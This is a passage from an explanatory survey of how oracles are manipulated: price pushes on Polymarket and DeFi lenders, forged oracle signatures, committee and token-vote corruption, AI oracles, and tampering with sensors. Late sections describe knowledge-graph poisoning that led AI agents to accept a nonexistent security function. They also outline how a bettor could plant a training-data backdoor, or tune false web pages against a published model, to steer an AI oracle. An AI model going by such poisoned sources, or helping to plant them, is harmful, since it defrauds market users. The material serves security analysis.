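The table overstates how clearly the money went from ordinary traders to manipulators. One person's gain on these contracts is another's loss, so if researchers pick out the biggest winners, the remaining traders will always show a loss. Some of the 821 may just have been lucky, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, and luck would also explain why the group only broke even in other windows. Binance's trade records include the price, size and direction of each order but not the trader's name, so nobody could match the winning wallets to the late orders.

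#### Could it have been hedging?

Hedging is an innocent explanation for at least part of the late trading. A market maker who has sold many contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises will lose money if it does, and buying some Bitcoin offsets that risk. These purchases could push the price up at the end of the window even if the market maker doesn't intend to manipulate it.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. When one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value, so there is almost nothing to hedge. Yet late trades overturned a third of these results. The timing also doesn't fit hedging, because market makers' exposure builds up throughout the window, while the Bitcoin trades arrive in a burst at the end.

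These replies are weaker for close contests, where late trading rose most. In a close contest, the contract is about to jump to either $0 or $1, so its value is extremely sensitive to Bitcoin's price in the last few seconds, and a market maker might reasonably wait until then to hedge. The evidence that Polymarket's contract caused the extra trading on Binance is therefore stronger than the evidence that all of it was manipulation.

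#### Longer windows and average prices

A longer bet should be harder to manipulate. In the researchers' mathematical model, each order before the deadline moves Bitcoin's price one step up or down, and some of the orders come from traders who know its true value. A manipulator's last order can change the bet's outcome only if the earlier orders have nearly cancelled out. The chance of this is 1/2 with one earlier order and (1 − π²)/2 with two, where π is the probability that an order comes from an informed trader. The chance falls toward zero as the number of orders grows.

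Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract fits this prediction. It used the same oracle and rule, but net order flow in its last ten seconds rose by only about 7 percent, with no detectable reversal afterwards.

The first version of the paper appeared on 30 June 2026, Bloomberg reported on it on 15 July, and Polymarket announced a change to the rule on 30 July. From 7 August the five-minute contract used a 30-second average instead of a single price, and from 14 August it used a 60-second average. A ten-second push moves a 60-second average by only a sixth as much as it moves the price itself.

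| | 12 Feb – 8 Apr | 20 May – 6 Aug | 14 Aug – 31 Oct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price used | Single | Single | 60-second average |
| Extra order flow in last 10 seconds, compared with 2025 | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Strong favourite loses when a late push opposes it | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
| Strong favourite loses in normal windows | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

After the switch, close contests no longer attracted more late trading than other contests. In the 79 days before the switch, 921 wallets met the definition of a manipulator and made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In the 79 days from 14 August, they made $8,000, although 323 of them were still trading. Dai and colleagues also found little sign that manipulators had spread their trades over the whole minute.

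But 6.2 percent of windows still met the old threshold for manipulation, compared with 10.3 percent just before the switch. If averaging did stop the manipulation, the researchers may have wrongly labelled more than half of their manipulated windows. Averaging stopped late orders from deciding the bets, whatever the traders' motives were. The fall in late trading doesn't rule out hedging as a motive, though, because an average makes the contract less sensitive to the last few seconds and leaves market makers with less to hedge.

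Averaging worked better here than it could have for YieldBlox or Nostra because many people are trading Bitcoin at any moment. Anyone trying to keep its price away from the market price for a full minute has to trade against all of them.

### From price feeds to faulty code

Flash-loan attackers have increasingly turned from manipulating prices to exploiting mistakes in smart contracts. Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*, reports on a study by Remo Stieger and Tim Hall in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. Stieger and Hall counted 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, which took $1.211 billion. Flaws in a protocol's logic accounted for 28 percent of losses up to January 2022 and 55 percent of losses after that.

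These percentages depend heavily on a few large thefts. The biggest attack took $197 million, and another, which exploited a protocol's voting system, took $181 million. Together they make up almost a third of all the losses. A falling share also doesn't mean that price manipulation became rare. The study ends two years before the attacks on Moonwell, Tectonic and Nostra, and it wouldn't have counted Nostra anyway, because that attacker didn't use a flash loan.

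Flash loans are mostly harmless. Chowdhary notes that thefts stayed at or below 0.5 percent of the money people borrowed this way in every six-month period but one.

Price attacks are often hard to distinguish from logic flaws. Wu and colleagues collected 276 attacks from October 2020 to March 2026, with losses of $524 million, and argue that a distorted price is often a symptom of another fault. One of their examples is the token XDK, whose code had a faulty recycling feature. When somebody sold XDK to a pool, the feature could remove XDK from the pool without removing a matching amount of the other asset.

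In the pool with 1,000,000 tokens and $1,000,000, deleting half the tokens in this way would raise the price to $2 without anyone adding money to the pool. The XDK attacker bought tokens with a flash loan, triggered the fault repeatedly to drive up the price, and sold the tokens back to the pool. A better oracle wouldn't have prevented this, because the attacker stole from the pool itself, not from a lender that relied on its price.

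Nobody has a complete count of these attacks. Wu and colleagues' list of the ten largest cases in 2025 and early 2026 starts with a $42 million theft from the trading platform GMX, followed by one of $9.6 million. It omits YieldBlox, which lost $10.2 million in the same period.

Developers often copy code from one another, so a single fault can expose several protocols. *DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes two tokens, Utopia and FFIST, that shared a faulty function. The fault let an attacker reduce a pool's token balance to the smallest possible unit, which made the price soar. Someone exploited it in Utopia on 20 July 2023, and the same attack hit FFIST seven hours later.

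## Falsifying what an oracle reports

The attackers who robbed YieldBlox and Nostra had to move a market price, so they needed tokens that few people traded. An attacker who can falsify an oracle's report doesn't have to move the price, so the method works even for Bitcoin. Its difficulty depends on who must approve a report before a smart contract acts on it, which may be the holder of one key, a committee, a crowd of voters or an AI model.

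### One signature

A price report normally carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. In July 2026, attackers got false reports past this check twice in five days.

Bonzo Lend, a lending protocol on the Hedera blockchain, used prices from the oracle provider Supra. On 10 July, an attacker deposited 250 SAUCE tokens, worth about $3.50, as collateral. About eleven minutes later, the attacker's own price update reached the blockchain and overstated the token's value by a factor of roughly a trillion. Within seconds the attacker had borrowed $9.05 million, according to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026).

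The update's signature consisted entirely of zeros, and the contract that checks Supra's signatures accepted it. Rekt's *Bonzo Finance* traces this to the equation behind the check. In simplified form, it is

s · g = h · K

Here s is the signature, g is a fixed value, h is a code computed from the message, and K is the signers' public key. In the real scheme these are points on a curve. Nobody can find an s that satisfies the equation for Supra's K without the private key. But if s and K are both zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0 for any message. The contract should have rejected zeros and checked that K was Supra's key before doing the calculation.

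The correct price returned 45 minutes later, and Bonzo paused lending five minutes after that. A second wallet had borrowed about $1 million in the meantime, but its owner contacted Bonzo and promised to return the money. Supra has since repaired the contract. QuillAudits, a security company, recommends that lenders compare two oracles for every asset they accept as collateral. A rule that rejected only sudden trillionfold price changes would have stopped this attack.

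Five days later, an attacker took 23.75 million USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, from the trading platform Ostium. Ostium offers perpetuals, as Mango Markets did, and pays traders' profits from a shared vault. The attacker opened bets on Bitcoin at a false price of $5,000 and closed them at the real price of about $60,000. In the main batch of trades, a deposit of about 1,000 USDC turned into about 11.86 million, according to the analysis of the public record in defiprime's *The Ostium Exploit*.

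Halborn says the attacker reportedly had the private key of an oracle that Ostium used, and signed price reports with future dates. Ostium's account, summarised in The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), mentions only unauthorised access to its systems outside the blockchain. The company found no evidence of a flaw in its smart contracts. Yet those contracts accepted a Bitcoin price 92 percent below the market, although no cryptocurrency's price is easier to check against other sources. If the code worked as intended, its developers trusted the signature too much.

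A code audit may not reveal this kind of weakness. In April 2026 an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO by compromising a single signer outside the blockchain, according to Runtime Verification. The signer confirmed messages between blockchains, a job similar to reporting prices because one blockchain has no direct access to what happened on another. OpenZeppelin, which audits smart contracts, points out that an audit examines a contract's code but typically not whether outside components create a single point of failure. It argues that requiring two independent verifiers would have stopped the attack.

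Additional signatures help only if they come from different people. In April 2026 Money On Chain halted its protocol because one oracle operator could sign the same price from several addresses and have each signature count separately. Anyone could become an oracle operator by buying and depositing enough of the protocol's token, so an attacker could have published any Bitcoin price within minutes, according to Money On Chain's *Panic Button Activation Incident Report*.

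Waiting before using a report can also help, because it gives others time to object. In 2023 an attacker used a false price to create 100 million of BonqDAO's euro tokens. BonqDAO blamed a line of code that read the newest report when it should have read one at least 20 minutes old. As with a time-weighted average, the drawback is that the price is outdated when the market moves quickly.

### A committee and its median

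Chainlink, the largest oracle provider, uses committees. In May 2025 its networks supplied prices for 68 percent of all the money that depended on oracles, according to Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Validity Is Not Enough*. The committee that reports the price of ether in dollars has 31 members, called nodes, which Chainlink selects. They agree on a price through a procedure called Off-Chain Reporting:

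1. One node acts as leader for the round and asks all the nodes for a price.
2. Each node gets a price from its own data source, signs it and sends it to the leader.
3. Once 21 nodes have answered, the leader waits a short time for the rest.
4. The leader sorts the prices from lowest to highest and sends every node the list with its signatures.
5. Each node checks the signatures. It approves the list if enough time has passed since the last update, normally an hour, or if the price has moved by more than about 0.5 percent.
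6. Once 11 nodes have approved the list, the leader circulates it, and the nodes send it to a smart contract. The contract supplies the median, or middle price, to anyone who asks.

The numbers 21 and 11 follow from f, the number of Byzantine nodes (malicious nodes that may behave in any way) that the committee can tolerate. The committee has 3f + 1 = 31 nodes, so f is 10. The leader can't wait for more than 2f + 1 = 21 answers, because the ten malicious nodes may never reply. Approval by f + 1 = 11 nodes guarantees that at least one of them is honest.

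If at most f nodes are malicious, the median of 2f + 1 or more prices always lies between the lowest and the highest honest price. If the median were above the highest honest price, it and every price above it would have to come from malicious nodes. A list of that length has at least f prices above the median, so at least f + 1 nodes would have to be malicious, but there are at most f. The same argument rules out a median below the lowest honest price.

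An average does not guarantee this. In one real update, two of the 31 nodes reported a price of about $27 billion, while the others reported between $3,862 and $3,892. The average would have been about $1.7 billion, but the median stayed within the range the other nodes reported. Zhai and colleagues could not tell whether the two nodes were faulty or malicious.

#### How far apart honest prices can be

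The proof is less reassuring when honest nodes disagree. Zhai and colleagues collected 84,097 lists of ether prices from March 2021 to June 2025. They removed incomplete lists and those with suspicious outliers, then treated all the prices in the remaining 72,711 as honest. In the most extreme list, the prices ran from $3,076.76 to $3,510.31, a range equal to 13.13 percent of the $3,302.30 median. Around that time, ether's price on a single exchange changed by more than 10 percent within a few minutes.

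Malicious nodes can move the median within this range. To raise it, all ten report extremely high prices, which fill the top ten places on the list. The median then moves up one place for each malicious node whose honest report would have been below the new median. If the leader is honest, the average shift is about 7 places out of 31.

A malicious leader can shift the median much further. After receiving all 31 prices, the leader keeps the highest 21 and claims that the others never arrived. The list now contains the ten false prices and the eleven highest honest ones, so the median is the highest honest price, which is as far as the proof allows it to move. The average shift is between 14 and 15 places.

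Zhai and colleagues applied both strategies to the real lists. For each list, they averaged the effect over all the ways the ten malicious nodes could have been distributed among the 31.

| Effect on the ether price | Honest leader | Malicious leader |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in any round | 3.57% | 8.47% |
| Largest fall in any round | 3.07% | 6.79% |
| Rise in the most exposed 1% of rounds | at least 0.55% | at least 1.58% |
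| Rise in the most exposed 10% of rounds | at least 0.17% | at least 0.49% |

The 8.47 percent comes from a single round. In about nine rounds out of ten, a malicious leader could have raised the price by less than half a percent, about the size of an ordinary update. The attack also requires ten of the 31 nodes to conspire and one of those ten to be leader, which would be the case in about a third of rounds. The study was a simulation and found no evidence of a real conspiracy.

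However, honest prices differ most when the market is moving fast, which is also when many loans become open to liquidation. While the most extreme list was in use, the lending protocol Aave carried out 13 liquidations of ether collateral. A malicious leader who pushed the price down would have shifted about 152 extra ether on average, worth about $490,000, from the borrowers to the liquidators.

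Small errors can also add up. The Ethereum Name Service, which rents out readable names for blockchain addresses, sets its fees in dollars and converts them into ether at Chainlink's price. If malicious leaders had inflated that price in every round for three years, the service would have lost about $1.9 million. That figure is an upper limit, because no group of ten nodes would supply the leader every time.

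Zhai and colleagues suggest removing the waiting period in step 3, so that a leader can no longer choose among extra prices. Nodes with slow connections would then lose some of their fees. A larger committee with the same number of malicious nodes would also help.

They also propose a replacement for the median. The contract would discard the f highest and f lowest prices, then average every f-th remaining price. In a committee of 31 with at most five malicious nodes, those nodes could move the result by no more than a quarter of the range of prices reported by honest nodes. This calculation cost only about 5 percent more to run on a test blockchain.

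None of this helps against source manipulation, because the honest nodes would all report the manufactured price.

### A vote among token holders

A median works for prices because a price can be slightly wrong without doing much harm. Many prediction markets are based on yes-or-no questions, and somebody has to interpret the rules and evidence to answer them. Polymarket leaves most of this interpretation to UMA, a protocol whose token holders vote on disputed answers.

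Whoever proposes an answer posts a bond, typically $750, and others have between two hours and two days to object (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). Anyone who disputes the answer posts an equal bond. If the dispute goes to a vote, people who have deposited UMA tokens as a stake submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so that nobody can copy the majority. The vote takes two to four days. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake.

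Most disputes aren't about manipulation. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 of UMA's votes and found that 54 percent ended in the verdict "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one.

UMA penalizes voters on the losing side, but it has no independent standard of truth. Whatever wins the vote counts as correct, so an attacker who controls the vote keeps their stake, and honest voters lose part of theirs. UMA relies on an indirect deterrent, since a corrupt decision should reduce the value of the attacker's tokens. That loss may have little to do with how much the attacker gains from one market.

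A dispute in March 2025 showed that a vote can contradict the public evidence. A Polymarket question with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Somebody proposed "yes" as the answer, although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Another user disputed it, but the voters upheld it, and the market paid those who had bet on a deal.

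Liu and colleagues treat this as a security failure. Polymarket called it an "unprecedented" attack by a large holder of UMA tokens, according to a news headline they cite. It's impossible to tell from the result alone whether the voters were corrupt or had misread the rules, but traders who bet on "no" lost their money either way.

#### How much stake is enough

Liu and colleagues propose a voting system in which manipulation costs more than it earns, an application of the profit condition. Voters commit part of their stake to each disputed question, and the system accepts the question only if

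W ≥ π/α

W is the total stake committed to the question, α is the share of the vote that decides the result, and π is the most a manipulator could gain. An attacker must control at least αW to win. If the attacker then loses this stake, the attack can't be profitable as long as αW is at least π. In UMA, α is 65 percent, so if a manipulator could gain $1.3 million, a total stake of at least $2 million would prevent a profit.

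A stake large enough to protect one question may be too small to protect several at once. Suppose one voter has a $1 million stake and is the only person backing two questions, each worth $600,000 to a manipulator. Corrupting one question would lose money, but corrupting both would earn $1.2 million while the voter could still lose only $1 million. The proposed system therefore divides each question's required stake among its voters and delays some questions if the total assigned to any voter exceeds that voter's stake.

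The attacker must lose the stake, which requires somebody to declare the vote wrong. In the proposal, the market pays out immediately after the vote, but the voters' stake stays locked for a further period. During that time, anyone can post a bond to appeal, and a trusted reviewer can then confiscate the stake and use it to compensate the losers. Users still have to trust that somebody will notice the error and appeal before the stake is released, and that the reviewer will be right.

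Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions. For each question, they treated the money in open bets as the possible gain and compared it with the stake of UMA's voters at the time. For 24 questions, the possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote, even if every voter had taken part. These are less than 1 percent of the questions, but an attacker can choose which one to attack. The count may be too low because it leaves out bets on the same event on other platforms.

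They then estimated the cost of getting enough voters to check the remaining questions, assuming that one voter's check cost $0.20 with an AI tool, $1 for about five minutes of human work, or $4 for about twenty minutes. For 99 percent of the questions, the necessary reward was at most about $20, $120 and $480 respectively, all less than a single $750 bond.

These rewards are low partly because one or a few voters with large holdings can often supply all the stake the formula requires, which leaves the answer to them alone. The simulation assumed that every voter checks the evidence and learns the correct answer before voting, so it didn't measure how often voters make mistakes.

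Some questions have no clear answer. Polymarket users have argued over whether an outfit worn by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was a suit, and whether a company's Bitcoin sale counted if it happened before the deadline but became public afterwards. Stake doesn't help here, because a reviewer can't fairly punish voters for a wrong answer if the rules don't determine the right one.

### An AI model as the oracle

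Like human voters, an AI model can interpret a question and read news reports, but it has no bets on the result. According to Kota, a bot that UMA uses costs about half a cent per question. The bot can also answer "too early", the most common verdict in UMA's votes.

In 2025 Chainlink Labs tested a single model on 1,660 settled Polymarket questions. It answered 89.3 percent correctly overall, with 99.7 percent on sport but only 84.3 percent on politics. Kota warns that these results may overstate the model's accuracy. All the questions came from heavily traded markets, which get plenty of news coverage, and the model may have remembered some answers from its training data.

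Kota tested whether several models would do better together, using 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model (GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text, GPT-4o in its tables). For each question, all three received the same set of up to ten sources from a search engine.

Individually, the models were right between 81.2 and 82.4 percent of the time. A majority vote raised this only to 82.9 percent, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence to 83.4 percent. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right with probability

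p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With p = 0.82, this gives 91 percent. The models fell far short of that because they tended to fail on the same questions. For example, when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time.

Some of these shared errors came from the sources. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* during a certain season. He did, but none of the ten articles mentioned it, and all three models answered "no". Other errors came from shared habits of reasoning. Another question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The models found figures suggesting it would, but all three answered "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become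 law.

Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and reconsider their answers. Accuracy in this version was only 76.1 percent, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to accept wrong answers. But according to the paper, the models changed only 88 answers, 45 from correct to wrong and 43 from wrong to correct. A net loss of two answers can't account for a drop of about seven percentage points, so most of the gap must have existed before the models saw one another's reasoning.

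Agreement between the models was more useful for identifying answers that might be wrong. When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 58 percent of the time. When all three agreed and their average confidence was high, as happened on 47 percent of the questions, they were right 97.9 percent of the time. Kota therefore suggests letting AI settle these questions and sending the rest to people, though AI would still settle about one in fifty wrongly. Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same questions that were used to measure accuracy, so results on new questions might be worse.

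#### Agents that believe a corrupted database

Unlike Kota's test, *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) examined deliberate attempts to deceive AI models. The paper uses "oracle" to mean a knowledge graph, a database that records things and the relations between them, rather than a blockchain service. The graph in the study described a company's software in about 42 million entries, and AI agents consulted it to answer questions about the code.

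The researchers inserted three entries, including one for a safety function that didn't exist. According to the false entries, this function protected the software against SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in text a user submits. They then asked agents whether the software had this protection, testing nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since superseded, 30 times each. One attempt timed out, and the agents accepted the false claim in the other 269.

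This perfect score depended on the wording of the question and on how plausible the false entries were. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general analysis of the software's security instead of a yes or no, acceptance fell to 3, 7 and 55 percent. In further tests of three models, none accepted an entry with a name like "hack_sanitize", while 15 to 32 percent of answers accepted entries with a smaller flaw, such as the wrong file type. The researchers also counted six hesitant answers from one model as acceptance because those answers endorsed the claim with caveats.

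In a different experiment, the database recommended obviously insecure code, and the models accepted it at most 20 percent of the time. They could recognise bad code from their training, but their training gave them no way to check whether a particular company's software contained a particular function.

Instructions to distrust outside data made no difference. A general request to reconsider the evidence made models as suspicious of genuine data as of false data. A second source worked much better. When three of the models could also search the code, where the function was missing, they accepted the false claim in 0, 0 and 25 percent of trials. These tests were small, with at most ten trials per model, and the second source clearly contradicted the database. An attacker who could corrupt both sources might still succeed.

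The 269 answers therefore don't show that the models reasoned badly. The models had one source, and it gave a clear answer. The study did not test people, who might also have believed the database.

#### Where the trust goes

An AI oracle removes one reason for distrust, since the model doesn't profit from a wrong answer as a token holder might. But users must still trust whoever writes the model's sources, whoever selects them and whoever trained the model.

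The choice of sources may matter as much as the choice of model. All three of Kota's models beat an earlier result of 69.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model using a different search system. The two tests differed in other ways too, but Kota thinks better search results explain part of the gap. Anyone who can influence the search results can influence the oracle. The journalist who invented a hot dog championship influenced several chatbots this way with one web page, despite having no financial stake in their answers.

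An attacker may also find a model easier to study than a group of voters. If an oracle's operator publishes the model and its instructions so that users can check its decisions, a bettor can privately test false pages until one produces the desired answer. Human voters would see the page only once, and they might ask who wrote it.

UMA's bot checks its answers against current Polymarket prices, on the reasonable assumption that traders usually know what happened. But in a market with few traders, a manipulator could both publish the false page and trade to push up the price that the bot uses to check its answer.

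Poisoned training data would be harder to notice than a false page. A backdoor could make a model answer "yes" whenever a question contained a certain phrase, and a bettor who helped write the question could include that phrase. The bettor would not need access to the developer's systems, because crawlers collect pages that anyone can publish. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. The main obstacles would be the developer's filters, which might remove the planted pages, and later training, which might weaken their effect. A vote among several models would help only if most of them lacked the backdoor, and models trained on the same web pages might share it.

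## Tampering with sensors and connected devices

Committees, voters and AI models all rely on some record of what happened. For weather, road traffic or the state of a factory, that record usually starts with a sensor, a device that turns a physical quantity into a number. Many sensors stand unattended in public places. People can use the same reading to settle a bet and to train an AI model.

An attacker can corrupt a reading at five points:

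| Point | What the attacker does | Where the attacker has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Changes the air, soil or water around the sensor | Beside the sensor |
| Sensing element | Sends sound, light or radio signals that the sensor misreads | Within range of the signal |
| Device software | Changes the number after the measurement | Anywhere, after a break-in |
| Network | Alters messages on their way, or sends forged ones | On the network or within radio range |
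| Enrolment | Registers devices that don't exist, or gives false locations for real ones | Anywhere |

### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle

Changing a sensor's surroundings is source manipulation, and it can take very little skill. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a landowner who dries a field so that working sensors overstate the carbon in its soil. The best-known suspected case involves a thermometer at Paris's main airport.

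In spring 2026 Polymarket ran a daily market on the highest temperature in Paris. According to the rules for 14 April, reproduced by the market tracker Struct, the result was the highest temperature recorded that day at one weather station, at Charles de Gaulle Airport. A bettor who wanted a higher result therefore needed only a few minutes of heat. If the market had used the 24-hour average, five extra degrees for 12 minutes would have raised the result by 0.04 degrees.

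On 6 April the temperature recorded at the station rose suddenly at about 7 pm, reaching 22°C after averaging 18°C that afternoon, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. On 15 April the recorded temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then jumped from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each jump set the maximum temperature recorded that day.

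Some traders made large profits from them. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* identified two winning accounts, and NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) identified a third. The Irish Examiner's *French police probe alleged tampering with weather sensor to win bets*, reprinted from *The Guardian*, gives a much larger combined sum for three wallets.

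| Account | Date | Stake | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoaqin | 6 April | $735 | Won nearly $14,000 | DL News |
| Jiuzhou | 15 April | $500 | Ended with more than $3,000 | DL News |
| xX25Xx | 15 April | $119 | Made $21,398 | NPR |
| Three wallets | 15 April | Not given | Made more than $280,000 | Irish Examiner |

The trader behind the third account must have paid about half a cent for each contract that paid out a dollar, so other traders thought the chance of a higher temperature was around 1 in 200. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, according to the analytics firm Bubblemaps. The trader later deleted the account.

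Winning a bet doesn't prove tampering, because after 6 April anyone who had heard about the first temperature jump could have bought very cheap contracts in the hope of a second. But at least one bet seems to have been placed just before the temperature rose. Betting on each of the two days was also more than twice the usual amount, and totalled about $1.4 million.

Accounts of the case differ on the profit and the dates. In *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win*, Mealha reports a profit of almost €30,000 on 6 April, about twice the figure in the other accounts, and dates the second jump to 19 April. Polymarket changed weather stations that day, which may explain the confusion over the date.

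#### The evidence for tampering

Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed both jumps and told Météo-France, the national weather service. So did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies data from the same station for insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather meets certain conditions. Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the second jump, though real warm air would normally have reached some of them.

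Humidity at the station also fell abruptly on 15 April, as it would if the air had been heated. Warm air can hold more moisture, so heating air from 16.9 to 21.9°C lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter even if the amount of water in it stays the same. Typing in a false temperature would not have changed the humidity reading, although an intruder in the station's software could have changed both.

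Users of weather and betting forums suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but this is a rumour, and some of the posts were plainly jokes. However, Hallali told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees without leaving an obvious trace.

Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for altering the operation of an automated data processing system. It cited its analysis of the data and "physical findings" on one of its instruments, which suggest that somebody had interfered with the equipment itself. The offence in the French penal code covers anyone who distorts how such a system works, so it could apply to placing a hot object beside a thermometer as well as to hacking. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €150,000 fine, which makes F in the profit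 condition large if the police can find the culprit.

#### A new station and a blocked website

From 19 April, Polymarket used a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. It did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the losing bets. The switch avoided a suspect instrument, but the result still depended on a single station, where a heat source would work just as well.

The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation in May 2026, according to the crypto exchange LCX. It found that Polymarket did not verify its users' identities, which makes it harder to connect a winning account with a person at the airport fence. On 16 July the French gambling regulator, the Autorité nationale des jeux (ANJ), ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website. One reason was that some bets were open to manipulation, as Kar-Gupta (2026) reports in *France blocks access to Polymarket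 website*. The regulator wrote only that weather sensors "may have been hacked".

The case for the block involved advertising as well as manipulation. ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* emphasizes the advertising, reporting that the site had 205,057 unique visitors from France in June and showed them live odds for bets it had no licence to offer. On 21 August Polymarket announced that it had challenged the decision in court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026).

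Weather betting has kept growing. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that Kalshi's climate and weather markets were on course for $1.1 billion of trading a year. Since 14 August, Kalshi has settled its New York temperature market with data from The Weather Company, a private forecaster, instead of the National Weather Service. This makes the market harder to manipulate by heating one sensor if the company combines readings from many stations, but not if it passes on the reading from a single station. The Weather Company may also earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts, which would give it a financial interest in the betting that its data settles.

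Gil describes weather markets as far less vulnerable to insider trading than other markets, because people have so little control over the weather. But the bettors at Charles de Gaulle, if they did tamper with the station, only had to control the air around one thermometer. Hallali worries mainly about aviation, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data to plan takeoffs and landings.

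### Sound, light and false satellite signals

A sensor can also give a false reading when the quantity it measures has not changed. Many phones and fitness trackers contain an accelerometer, a chip that detects movement from the motion of a tiny weight on springs. Sound of the right pitch makes the weight vibrate, and the chip's electronics may register the vibration as movement of the whole device.

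Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, played sound at 20 models of accelerometer from five manufacturers. They could push the readings of 75 percent of the models away from the true value and make 65 percent produce readings of their choice. With a $5 speaker, they added steps to a Fitbit's count without anyone walking. An insurer that gave discounts for exercise would have received those steps as genuine data.

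Light can have a similar effect on microphones. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues varied the brightness of a laser beam in the pattern of a spoken command and aimed it at voice-controlled devices. The microphones responded as they would to speech, at distances of up to 110 metres. The attack needed a clear line of sight, so moving a device away from the window would have prevented it.

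Satellite positioning matters for oracles and training data because many readings are useful only with a location attached. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, and the traditional civilian ones carry no digital signature. A nearby transmitter can therefore drown them out with imitations timed to match a different location.

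*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys, 2017) describes a test on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. With the owner's permission, a team from the University of Texas at Austin took a transmitter aboard. They first sent signals that matched the real ones, then gradually shifted the position that the yacht's receiver calculated. The yacht appeared to be drifting off its route, so the crew steered it back, which turned it off its real route while the chart still showed a straight line.

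No alarm sounded, because the false error looked like the effect of a slowly changing ocean current. A sudden jump of a kilometre would have been obvious to anyone on the bridge.

These attacks fall between the two kinds of oracle manipulation. A thermometer in heated air correctly reports the temperature around it, but the yacht's receiver reported a false position, so this was not source manipulation. Nobody altered a message after the measurement either. The practical test is whether a second instrument would agree. Another thermometer in the same hot air would also read high, whereas a compass or radar could have contradicted the yacht's GPS.

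### Replayed readings and forged messages

Even when a sensor measures correctly, the device's software can replace the reading. The most famous example is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses a version that closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the centrifuges. The malware first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them in a loop so that the plant's operators and safety systems saw normal values while the pressure rose.

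Replaying old data is effective because the data is genuine, with the right range, the right amount of noise and the right relationships between sensors. An exact repeat every 21 seconds reveals the replay only to someone who is looking for repeats.

**The network** is another point of attack if devices send readings without proof of who sent them. Since the 2000s, many cars have had a small radio sensor in each tyre that reports its pressure. *Security and Privacy Vulnerabilities of In-Car Wireless Networks* (Rouf, Miller and colleagues, 2010) showed that these messages could be picked up from about 40 metres away. Each message identified its sensor by a fixed 32-bit number and contained no other proof that it was authentic. The researchers copied the format and sent false readings from one moving car to another, which switched on the second car's low-pressure warning.

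The receiving car also did not check whether the readings made sense. If a tyre reads flat in one message and normal in the next, the cause is more likely to be a radio problem than a puncture. Signatures would stop a stranger from forging messages, but they would not have helped at Natanz, where the plant's own equipment supplied the false values.

### Fake devices and networks that pay for data

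An attacker who can't corrupt existing devices may be able to add new ones. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published *Google Maps Hacks*, a video in which he pulls 99 phones through Berlin in a small handcart. Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the speed of the phones on each road, and it showed a traffic jam on streets that were nearly empty. The phones and their locations were real, and the error came from assuming that 99 slow phones meant dozens of slow cars.

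Software can imitate the phones as well. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) created fake drivers on the navigation app Waze. ("Sybil" is the usual term for many false identities under one person's control.) A single fake driver could report nonexistent congestion and make the app reroute real drivers. The attack worked because Waze had no strong check on a device's reported location.

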